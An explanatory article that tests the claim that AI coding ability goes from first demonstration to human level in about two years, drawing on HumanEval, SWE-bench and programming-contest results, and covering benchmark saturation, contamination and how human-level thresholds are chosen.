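# Does the two-year path from demonstration to human level on single coding tasks extend to software work in general?

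## The claim that coding tasks go from demonstration to human level in two years

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write computer programs. Researchers track their progress at programming by giving them fixed collections of tasks and counting how many they complete. On several of these collections, an early system completed some of the tasks, which was impressive, but it was too unreliable to depend on. A couple of years later, the best systems scored about as well as competent programmers. The two-year pattern is the informal claim that AI typically takes about two years to go from such a demonstration to human level on a given coding task. Some people infer that other software tasks, including ones that AI does badly today, will follow the same path.

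SWE-bench Verified tests how well models fix bugs, using 500 real problems from open-source projects. According to Gradient Institute's *AI in software engineering*, the best models in mid-2024 resolved about a third of these problems, and the best two years later resolved roughly 95%. Gradient Institute cautions that such scores overstate reliability in practice, where requests are often vague and the surrounding code is large and poorly documented.

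The claim has no agreed source or standard wording. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) come close to stating it in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. They reviewed cases from science, mathematics, medicine and software in which AI overtook human experts, and concluded that "where crossings happen" the passage from well below expert to expert level has repeatedly taken one to two years. However, their starting point is higher than a first demonstration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best model already scored 39% at the outset, against 65% for experts with doctorates. Their conclusion also excludes tasks on which AI has not yet caught up.

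An older version of this question is how long machines took to cross the range of human skill in games. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists studies of this for chess, Go, draughts and StarCraft. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that began from an AI Impacts prompt, split this progress into two stages, from the worst performance to average human skill and from average to superhuman skill. The two-year pattern starts at "impressive but not yet useful", which is a judgement about a machine rather than a point on a fixed scale of human skill.

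### How a coding test works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. One task might be to write a function that takes two dates and returns the number of days between them. A program runs the model's code on, say, twenty pairs of dates with known answers, and counts the task as solved only if all twenty results are right. This program is an automatic check, which means that no human has to judge whether the work succeeded. The check takes few resources to run and is repeatable, but it scores clumsy code the same as good code if both give the right answers.

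Automatic checks can also fail correct work. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) audited the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks and rejected roughly a third of those tasks as broken. In one bug-fixing task, the check required particular text strings and log formats that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct repair failed. Tasks like this keep the highest score a system can earn honestly below 100%, so a system stuck at 90% may have little room left to improve on the benchmark.

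A benchmark is saturated when its best scores are so high that it no longer separates systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. The index approaches 1 as the top five models become indistinguishable. For a 500-task benchmark with a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 92%, the paper's default settings give about 0.85, which it classes as high. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 were in the high or very high range.

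A high value does not prove that models have reached human level. The same formula gives about 0.95 for scores of 33% and 30%, even though models with those scores fail most of the tasks. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and use "saturation" only for benchmarks whose top scores are also near the ceiling. Models can also reach human level without saturating a benchmark, because they can exceed a human score and still differ measurably from one another.

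Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment on SWE-bench, the family of bug-fixing tests that includes SWE-benchVerified. Given only the written description of a bug, models identified the file containing it far more often in the benchmark's projects than in other projects, which suggests they relied more on recalling training data than on diagnosing the bug. Contamination probably makes the path to human level look shorter than it was, because solutions have more time to leak into training data as a benchmark ages.

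### A passage between two thresholds

The two years is a transit time, meaning the time a task takes to go from demonstration to human level. People often confuse it with a doubling time, the time in which a growing quantity doubles. A benchmark score cannot keep doubling, because a score of 30% can double to 60%, but doubling again would take it past 100%.

The best-known doubling time in this field is that of the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study by the evaluation nonprofit METR, found that the horizon at 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it doubles about 3.4 times in two years, an elevenfold increase. Whether that is enough to reach human level depends on the task. If the horizon has to grow by a factor of k and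 its doubling time is D, the transit from demonstration to human level takes D × log₂(k). A steady doubling time is therefore no evidence that the transit time is the same for every task. With a seven-month doubling time, a task that needs fourfold growth reaches human level in 14 months, while one that needs hundredfold growth takes nearly four years to get there.

The choice of thresholds has an equally large effect. Here is an invented series of best scores on one benchmark:

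| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 87% | 90% |

Going from demonstration to human level takes two years if demonstration means a score of 20% and human level means 80%. Starting at 50% instead shortens the time to one year, and starting at 5% lengthens it to four. If the start stays at 20%, setting human level at 50% gives one year and setting it at 90% gives four. All of these choices are defensible. An average programmer in a hurry might score 50% on such a test, and an expert with plenty of time might score 90%.

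AlphaCode, a contest-programming system that DeepMind presented in 2022, shows how hard it is to date the demonstration that starts the two-year path. In *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, the computer scientist Aaronson called it astounding but noted that it generated a million candidate programs for each problem, discarded nearly all of them, and solved about a third of the problems. Its final score was comparable to that of a mediocre human programmer, but its single attempts were so unreliable that they barely amounted to a demonstration.

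### The argument in premises

Written out, the inference from past tasks to future ones runs as follows:

1. Several coding tasks took about two years to go from the party-trick stage to human level.
2. Those tasks are representative of software tasks in general.
3. Whatever drove the improvement will continue.
4. Therefore other software tasks will take about two years from their own party-trick stage.

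The historical premise can be checked once someone has set the thresholds, but it is harder to check whether the tasks are representative. Shi and colleagues compared 16 combinations of model and supporting software across 54 benchmarks and found that a single shared factor explained most of the variation. A model that does better on one benchmark usually does better on the others, which is some reason to expect improvement to spread. But the premise is about how fast models improve, and this finding only covers how they rank against each other. The same model could lead on every benchmark even if progress were several times faster on contest problems than on speeding up slow software.

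*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) reports that gains are often specific to one benchmark, and that scores frequently drop on a new, harder benchmark in the same field. The drop might come from the added difficulty or from contamination that had inflated the earlier scores, and the paper does not separate the two.

Some of the regularity behind the two-year figure may also be a selection effect. If designers keep choosing tasks just beyond the reach of current models, the choice of tasks is not independent of how soon models master them. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends designing new benchmarks so that leading models initially score between 0.1% and 10%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, and a speaker on Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*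 said that very good ones last a year or two.

As for continuity, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that extrapolation has worked reasonably well for Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, but cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found both: the best scores on some benchmarks grew continuously, but on others they levelled off, or stagnated and then improved in a burst. A forecast extrapolated from the stagnation before a burst would have been too pessimistic.

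### Other tasks, later years, whole projects

People often conflate extending the pattern to other tasks, to later years, and from separate tasks to whole projects or jobs, but each extension needs its own evidence.

The Second Thoughts blog post *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody could have predicted from speech-recognition scores in 2013 that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. Solar panels have fallen in price faster than wind turbines, and the post suggests that AI may likewise improve at different rates on different kinds of work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) offers evidence of more even progress. In thousands of evaluations by workers of tasks from the labour market, AI's success rate rose at a similar pace for short and long tasks. That counts against the idea that long tasks are fundamentally different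 from short ones. It is weaker evidence about different kinds of software work, because it compares tasks by length.

Forecasts for later years may be too cautious. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fitted a trend to the time horizons of leading models released before the era of coding agents, which are systems that write, run and revise code with little supervision. All 8 later models exceeded the trend, and the median horizon was 3.6 times the predicted one. The paper warns that the choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have contributed, and that the result does not establish continued acceleration. Still, a forecast that assumed the earlier pace would hold would have been too slow, and two years is not necessarily a minimum.

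Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues that large projects do not divide neatly into separate tasks, because finishing one part helps a programmer understand the rest. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* replies, in effect, that teams already divide anything that takes years of labour into milestones and give the pieces to different people, so human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. The disagreement depends on how much of what programmers learn along the way can go into a written handover. If most of it can, scores on separate tasks are a fair guide to performance on whole projects.

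Results on isolated coding tasks are an imperfect guide to performance on whole projects because errors accumulate. If a system has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of twenty dependent steps, it completes all twenty in about 36% of attempts, assuming that failures are independent and it never repairs one. A system that notices and fixes its mistakes does much better, but tests of isolated tasks do not measure that ability across a project.

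Software jobs include work other than programming. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* divides software work into deciding what to build, executing it and delivering it, and argues that AI compresses execution while deciding and delivering resist automation. This claim is as much a forecast as a finding. Reaching human level on every coding benchmark would not test it, because the benchmarks cover execution.

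### Equal durations and different dates

If every software task took two years to go from demonstration to human level, a task first demonstrated in 2021 would have reached human level in 2023, and one first demonstrated in 2026 would reach it in 2028. The pattern would give no date for a task that AI cannot yet do even as a demonstration, because it covers only the time between the two stages.

Recent scores show this spread in when tasks reach human level. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that the best scores on every major benchmark it followed rose between 2020 and 2025, but that benchmarks passed 90% at different times. Within software, Shi and colleagues describe a sharp split in 2026. Models had nearly saturated tests of short functions and contest problems and were improving quickly at fixing bugs and adding features to existing projects, but they still struggled to make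 software run faster. This split could arise because the tasks were first demonstrated at different times and then took equally long to reach human level, or because they were first demonstrated at the same time and took different lengths of time. Scores from a single point in time are not enough to determine which happened. The data are also censored, because the full duration can't yet be measured for tasks still short of human level.

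Four questions therefore apply to every case that someone offers for or against the pattern.

- When did the clock start, and which system's performance marks the party-trick stage?
- When did it stop, and at what score?
- Who were the humans, and under what conditions did they work? Margondai and colleagues describe a medical comparison in which an AI system reached at least 80% on difficult diagnoses and physicians averaged 20%, but the physicians were generalists whom the researchers had denied search engines and the advice of colleagues.
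- Who or what checked the work? Companies often grade their own models, and an automatic check sees only what its tests cover. As the title of METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) indicates, a proposed code change, or PR, can pass the tests and still be one that the people who maintain the project would turn down.

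## Writing short functions: HumanEval

Of the single coding tasks, writing short functions fits the two-year pattern most simply. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard benchmark, HumanEval, together with Codex, a GPT language model that OpenAI had trained further on public Python code. For each of HumanEval's 164 Python problems, the model receives the first line of a function and a short description of what it should do, and an automatic check runs the model's code on an average of 7.7 tests. The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of the code on the code-sharing site GitHub, which already held solutions to many existing problem sets.

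One problem is to add up the odd numbers that sit at even positions in a list, counting positions from zero. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, because 5 and 7 are odd and sit at positions 0 and 2. A correct solution takes a few lines:

```python
def solution(lst):
    total = 0
    for i in range(0, len(lst), 2):
        if lst[i] % 2 == 1:
            total += lst[i]
    return total
```

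The largest version of Codex passed the tests for this problem in about 17% of attempts. It passed in 90% of attempts on an easier problem, adding one to every number in a list, and in 0.5% on a harder one, unscrambling a string of text.

### One attempt and a hundred

The usual HumanEval score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves on one attempt. Pass@k extends this to k attempts and counts a problem as solved if any of them passes. To estimate it for one problem, Chen and colleagues generated n attempts, counted the c correct ones and calculated

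pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all fail. The fraction is therefore the chance that k attempts picked at random include no correct one. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 2 are correct. For k = 5, C(8, 5) = 56 and C(10, 5) = 252, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. An obvious shortcut is to treat the observed 20% as the exact success rate, which gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. It comes out too low on average, because the 20% is itself only an estimate from a few attempts. They used 200 attempts per problem and averaged the results over all the problems.

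Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on one attempt and 72.3% when given a hundred attempts (the paper's abstract gives 70.2%). This gap is a good marker of the party-trick stage. For most problems, at least one of the hundred functions was correct, but identifying it required the benchmark's tests, which a programmer starting on a new function may not have.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the gain remains without those tests. They used Codex-S, a variant with extra training on standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems on one attempt and 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to pick the best of a hundred attempts. When they instead picked the attempt to which the model assigned the highest probability, it solved 44.5%.

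The label "party trick" is fair only for unsupervised work. A production version of Codex already powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Such a tool can save time even if many of its suggestions are wrong, because the programmer can reject a bad one quickly.

### Dating the climb to 90%

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the next source of scores after Codex. Later scores come from Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* and from *simple evals*, a table of results that OpenAI maintained until July 2025.

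| Model | Date | Solved on one attempt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | Chen and colleagues |
| Codex | July 2021 | 28.8% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 48.1% | OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 67.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 88.2% | *simple evals* |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 91.0% | *simple evals* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 92.0% | Anthropic |
| o4-mini, high setting | 2025 | 99.3% | *simple evals* |

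Two possible starts and two possible finishes give four transit times:

| Start | Finish at 67% (GPT-4) | Finish at 90% (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, mid-2020 | just under 3 years | just under 4 years |
| Codex, July 2021 | 1 year 8 months | 2 years 10 months |

Starting with Codex gives one time to human level below two years and one above. Starting with GPT-3 is also reasonable. Chen and colleagues recall that its ability to write simple programs was rudimentary but exciting, so it was a demonstration in the ordinary sense, even though it later scored 0% on their benchmark. Part of the time between GPT-3 and Codex passed because no one had yet trained a large model on code. A GPT model the same size as Codex, without the extra training on code, also solved none of the problems.

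The 90% mark is harder to date than the table suggests. *L2MAC* (2023) reported 90.2% in October 2023 for a system of several cooperating agents running on GPT-4. If that system counts, the 90% mark was reached two years and three months after Codex, earlier than the table shows. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists 91% and 94.4% for two other systems built on GPT-4.

Reported scores for GPT-4 alone also vary. The survey lists both 67% and 82%, and *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) measured 88.4%. Different model versions and prompts probably explain much of this spread. With 164 problems, a score of 90% also has a standard error from sampling of about 2.3 percentage points, so 88% and 92% are not clearly different. The best systems therefore reached about 90% between late 2023 and mid-2024, roughly two and a quarter to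 three years after Codex.

### "Human level" without a human score

Neither threshold for human level is based on measuring people. Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had completed an introductory computer science course to solve more of the problems than Codex, but they did not test this. The GPT-4 report claims human-level performance on professional and academic exams, where OpenAI could compare the model with real test takers, but it lists GPT-4's HumanEval score in a separate table that compares only AI systems.

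*Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs* (2024) describes GPT-4's score of 67.0% as "human-level performance" but gives no human score for comparison. In a user study reported in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (2022), experienced programmers rated code that models had written for HumanEval problems. Their ratings show how useful they found the code, but not how many of the problems they would have solved themselves.

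### Stricter tests

HumanEval's tests also let some wrong code through. Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a program that adds tests to an existing benchmark. For each HumanEval problem, ChatGPT generated about 30 inputs meant to expose mistakes. EvalPlus then altered these inputs, for instance by repeating an item in a list or adding one to a number, to produce about a thousand more. A solution passes only if its output matches that of a corrected reference solution on every input. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, compared with the 9.6 that Liu and colleagues counted in the original.

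One of the problems is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's function sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a Python data type that does not preserve order. The function passed all the original tests but failed the new ones.

On HumanEval+, which uses stricter tests, GPT-4 fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had done no better than ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it on the stricter ones. Weak models lost points too, so stricter tests lower the whole curve and not only its end, but models still reach a fixed 90% threshold later. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists CodeTree, a system running on GPT-4o, at 94.5% on HumanEval but 86.0% on HumanEval+, which is below the threshold.

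EvalPlus also produced, by accident, the closest thing to a human score. Each HumanEval problem comes with a reference solution written by a person, and Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of them. One function meant to recognise valid dates rejected 31 December 1999 because of missing brackets. If the 18 count as failures, the human solutions score 146 out of 164, or 89%. The comparison is rough, since the people who wrote them were not sitting a test, and three of the defects were slow code rather than wrong answers. Taken at face value, that score puts GPT-4 well below human level in 2023 and CodeTree close to it a year or so later.

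### Solutions in the training data

Some of the rise in scores may reflect contamination. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) searched two public collections of training data, the Pile and the Stack, for programs that matched HumanEval's reference solutions in text or structure. It found perfect matches for 12.2% of the solutions in the Pile and 18.9% in the Stack. Without the matched problems, the score of StarCoderBase, an open model trained on the Stack, fell from 30.5% to 22.6%.

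That drop does not prove that the model had memorised answers. Many short functions are standard idioms, so a match can arise without anyone copying the benchmark, and problems with common solutions are probably easier anyway. *The Fault in our Stars* (2024) looked instead for near-copies of the reference solutions in model-generated code. It found hardly any from StarCoder and two related models, more from CodeGen-2.5, and the most from GPT-3.5, whose training data outsiders cannot inspect.

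The studies also disagree about whether contamination changes how models rank. Riddell and colleagues saw no change in the ranking of the few models they tested, but *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) found that rankings differed between contaminated and uncontaminated tests. All of this evidence comes from models older than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HumanEval had been public for nearly three years when those two models passed 90%, so contamination could account for some of the rise from 67%, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

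### What short functions leave out

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that HumanEval problems are typically single functions that take fewer than 20 lines to solve. The model does not have to read existing code or work out which file to change. The description usually includes examples, which leave little doubt about what the user wants, although Liu and colleagues found some descriptions too vague. The function's name and inputs are already fixed, so there is almost nothing to design.

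Progress on HumanEval was unusually predictable. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it forecast the model's pass rate on part of the benchmark from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. But these forecasts relate computing power to success on one set of problems, so they don't show when models will succeed on a different set.

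The GPT-4 Technical Report shows that the model did much worse on harder problems, even when the answers were short programs. On LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones.

Codex also did worse on longer instructions. Chen and colleagues tested it on chains of simple text operations, such as converting a string to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each additional operation cut its pass rate by a factor of two to three. A person who can chain two such operations should be able to chain any number.

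By 2024, HumanEval scores also said little about the size of the differences between leading models. Anthropic compared three of its models on HumanEval and on an internal test of changes to real open-source projects, which typically involved editing three or four files:

| Model | HumanEval | Changes to real projects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 73.0% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84.9% | 38% |
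| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% | 64% |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, so HumanEval scores were still somewhat informative about larger tasks. But from Opus to 3.5 Sonnet, the HumanEval score rose 7 points while the internal test score rose 26. A forecaster who had seen only the HumanEval scores could not have worked out the internal test scores or predicted when they would reach 90%. Anthropic ran the internal test on its own models, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures.

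### What has replaced HumanEval

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, reports that leading models score 95% or more on HumanEval and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the dataset. Researchers still use HumanEval to test smaller models. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) used it after adding a step to remove stray characters that had made correct programs fail.

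Several newer benchmarks add something that HumanEval lacks. BigCodeBench requires models to use a wide range of software libraries, and *Vibe Coding* reports top scores of only around 60% on it. If that figure is current, near-perfect scores on HumanEval do not extend even to every other code-generation benchmark. LiveCodeBench keeps adding contest problems with known release dates, which makes contamination easier to detect, and SWE-bench uses bugs from real projects.

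According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), developers launching leading models in 2026 most often report coding results on Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE. DeepSWE has 113 long tasks in 91 code repositories, with new checks written by hand. An independent judge disputed those checks' verdicts in 1.4% of runs, compared with 32.4% for SWE-Bench Pro, which took its tests from existing projects.

Larger tasks also make pass@k less practical. *Beyond Pass@k* points out that making ten or twenty independent attempts is quick and cheap for a short function but expensive for work across a whole repository, which takes many steps. *Trace2Eval* (2026) departs further from HumanEval's format. It takes its tasks from real sessions between users and coding agents, and AI judges score the finished work on code quality and user experience as well as on whether it functions.

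## Solving programming contest problems

Programming contests provide the human scores that HumanEval lacks. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) describes the usual format. Competitors get five to ten new problems and about three hours to write programs that solve them. A server runs each program on hidden tests and reports whether it passed all of them, and wrong or late submissions lower the competitor's rank. Thousands of people attempt the same problems at the same time, so a system that enters can be ranked against them as well as scored on the percentage of problems it solves.

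One problem, called Backspace, gives two strings of letters and asks whether someone could produce the second by typing the first and pressing backspace in place of some of its letters. For "ababa" and "ba" the answer is yes, because pressing backspace instead of the first and fourth letters leaves "ba". A program could try all 32 combinations of key presses for a five-letter string, but the strings can be 100,000 letters long and the program has two seconds, so it needs a faster method. DeepMind's AlphaCode found one that compares the strings from the end. If the last letters match, the program keeps them and moves on to the letters before them. If they differ, the typist must have pressed backspace there, which also deletes the letter before it, so the program skips both. The program is about 25 lines long, and most of the difficulty is in thinking of the method.

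Contests also check programs more strictly than most benchmarks. Li and colleagues read through programs that had passed HumanEval's tests and estimated that 30% were wrong. The figure was 4% for their own collection of contest problems, to which they had added extra tests. Because organisers write new problems for each contest, a system that finished training beforehand cannot have seen the solutions.

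Codeforces, a contest site with more than 500,000 active users, gives each competitor a rating similar to a chess Elo rating. Under Elo's formula, the chance that player A beats player B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A 400-point lead gives a 91% chance of winning.

A percentile also depends on who is counted. AlphaCode's estimated rating of 1238 was higher than that of 72% of recently active users, yet more than half the entrants in an average contest beat it. Li and colleagues suggest this is because stronger competitors enter more often. OpenAI later put a slightly higher rating, 1258, at the 62nd percentile, so percentiles from different papers are not strictly comparable.

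### A million programs per problem

DeepMind introduced AlphaCode in February 2022. It worked in five steps:

1. The team trained a language model on 715 gigabytes of public code, then on solutions to about 13,000 contest problems.
2. For each new problem the model wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. The team varied the difficulty rating and topic labels in its instructions so that the programs would differ.
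3. The system ran every program on the example inputs printed in the problem statement and discarded those that gave the wrong output, which removed about 99%.
4. A second model invented further inputs. Programs that produced the same outputs on all of them went into one cluster, since they were probably the same solution written in different ways.
5. The system submitted one program from each of the ten largest clusters, starting with the largest. Correct programs agree with one another, while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways, so a large cluster is more likely to be correct.

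More sampling helped, but each tenfold increase in the number of programs raised the share of problems solved by less than six percentage points. On the problems the team used for development, the best version solved 21.0% with a thousand programs per problem, 26.2% with ten thousand, 31.8% with a hundred thousand and 34.2% with a million.

Li and colleagues then tested AlphaCode on ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 entrants. On average it finished in the top 54.3%, with results ranging from the top 21% to the top 74%. AlphaCode did not compete live, so the team had to simulate its time penalties. Its average would have been in the top 48.4% under the most lenient assumption and the top 77.2% under the harshest, so it is fair to say that AlphaCode performed at about the level of the median entrant, but this depends on how fast one assumes it would have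 been.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (December 2023) describes a successor that kept this design but used the company's Gemini models and added a model to score the programs in each cluster and pick the best. On 77 problems from 12 contests, it solved 43%, compared with 25% for the original, and finished ahead of an estimated 85% of entrants. It needed only about a hundred programs per problem to match AlphaCode's performance with a million, but Google DeepMind still called it too costly to run at scale.

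General-purpose models were still far behind. GPT-4o scored above 90% on HumanEval in May 2024, so its short functions were about as good as the benchmark's human reference solutions. But OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a Codeforces rating of 808 for the same model, which put it at the 11th percentile of contest programmers.

### Learning from programs that pass

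OpenAI closed that gap mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Contest problems suit it well because an automatic check can supply the reward. OpenAI's report gives few details of the training, but *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a version run at the chipmaker Nvidia.

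At each training step, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 64 problems. Each attempt is a long stretch of reasoning followed by a program. The trainer runs the program and gives a reward of 1 if it earns full marks and 0 otherwise. It then compares each attempt's reward with the average reward for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so a passing attempt is 0.75 above it and a failing one is 0.25 below. The trainer adjusts the model to make the reasoning in passing attempts more likely and the reasoning in failing attempts less likely.

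If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 pass, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of getting both passes and failures is 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶. That is under 2% when p is one in a thousand, about 15% when p is one in a hundred, and 81% when p is one in ten. The method therefore works best on problems that the model already solves occasionally. This is roughly what the party-trick stage means, and it may be one reason progress was so fast once it began.

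OpenAI measured the effect by simulating Codeforces contests held after its models' training data ended:

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with hand-built selection | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

The fourth system was a version of o1 that OpenAI tuned for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading contest for school pupils. Its selection procedure resembled AlphaCode's. OpenAI split each problem into its subtasks, generated 10,000 programs for each subtask, clustered them and submitted 50 per problem, the limit for human contestants. Under the pupils' time limit, the system scored 213 points out of 600, which put it at the 49th percentile. With 50 programs per problem chosen at random, it would have scored about 156. When OpenAI raised the submission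 limit to 10,000 per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal.

OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems without any of that machinery. It generated about a thousand programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. They scored 396 points, enough for gold within the normal submission limit. During training, o3 had learned on its own to check its solutions to some problems by writing a second program that was slow but simple, and comparing its output with that of the fast one on small inputs.

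Reinforcement learning explains only part of the progress, at least for smaller models. In the Nvidia work, a small model's score on the 2025 IOI problems rose from 21.7% to 46.7% after it trained on worked solutions from a stronger model. Reinforcement learning then added less than two points. Without the worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised the score only to 24.9%.

### Does mass sampling count?

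Contest rules don't penalize AlphaCode for generating a million programs, just as they don't penalize a human competitor for considering and rejecting ideas. Only submissions count, and AlphaCode made an average of 2.4 for each problem it solved. But the number of programs matters a great deal to someone who wants to use the system. Fewer than 1% of the programs from AlphaCode's largest model passed even the example tests, so a single attempt would almost always fail. Picking out a good program also depends on tests that a programmer may not have, as it did with Codex's hundred attempts.

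AI reached roughly the level of the median contest entrant in February 2022 if mass sampling counts, and years later if it does not. Without mass sampling, GPT-4o was still at the 11th percentile in May 2024, and o1-preview was the first model in OpenAI's series to pass the median.

The contrast between one attempt and many is less sharp for reasoning models, however. Within a single attempt, o1 can try an approach, run the code, find a mistake and start again, so one attempt now includes some of the search that AlphaCode did across a million programs. Extra attempts still help. With one program per problem, the larger of Nvidia's two general contest models scored 304 points on the 2025 IOI problems, below the gold threshold of 438. It scored 502 after five rounds in which it generated up to 200 programs, submitted ten and used the results to guide the next round.

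### Beating the champions

The World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) took place in Baku on 4 September 2025. Each of the 139 university teams had three members, one computer and five hours for 12 problems. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said that the company's system solved all 12, while the best human team solved 11. The system solved 11 problems on the first submission and the hardest one on the ninth. OpenAI used GPT-5 together with an experimental reasoning model, which also chose what to submit. The models could run code but had no internet access.

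An official ICPC judge assessed OpenAI's submissions alongside the human entries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. Google's Gemini solved 10 problems, including one that no university team solved, and would have earned second place. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) acknowledges that ICPC confirmed Gemini's solutions but did not examine the system that produced them. Each student team shared one computer, but neither result shows how much computing power the companies used.

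A single win is also weaker evidence than a long record. In December 2025 an agent built by the Japanese company Sakana AI beat 804 people in a four-hour contest on the site AtCoder to find the best approximate solution to a planning problem. But CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) reports that the agent's overall rating would have placed it only 66th among active users.

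By mid-2026 the results were more lopsided. In July, OpenAI entered an exhibition match against the 12 human finalists at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, which it also sponsored. *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five algorithm problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that the system also won the division for approximate solutions, even though the organisers had picked a problem meant to favour people.

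At the 2026 IOI, a contest-specific version of Nvidia's larger model scored 535 points, compared with 498 for the best student. Ficek and colleagues ran it under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the contestants, but the organisers did not supervise the run and the result is unofficial.

### Which human stops the clock

Two systems are reasonable candidates for the party-trick stage. Codex, from July 2021, solved about 3% of the competition-level problems in one collection when it had a thousand attempts at each, and almost none with one attempt. AlphaCode came seven months later. The transit times to different groups of people are:

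| Human standard | First system to reach it | From Codex | From AlphaCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Codeforces entrant | AlphaCode (approximately), February 2022 | 7 months | none |
| Top 15% of entrants | AlphaCode 2, December 2023 | 2 years 5 months | 1 year 10 months |
| Best ICPC finalists | OpenAI's system, September 2025 | 4 years 2 months | 3 years 7 months |
| Best AtCoder finalists, algorithm division | OpenAI's system, July 2026 | 5 years | 4 years 5 months |

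The two-year pattern holds for programming contests if human level means the top 15% of entrants. AI took far less than two years to reach the level of the median entrant and about four years to reach that of the champions. Someone who chose the standard after seeing the dates could therefore use contests to confirm the pattern or refute it.

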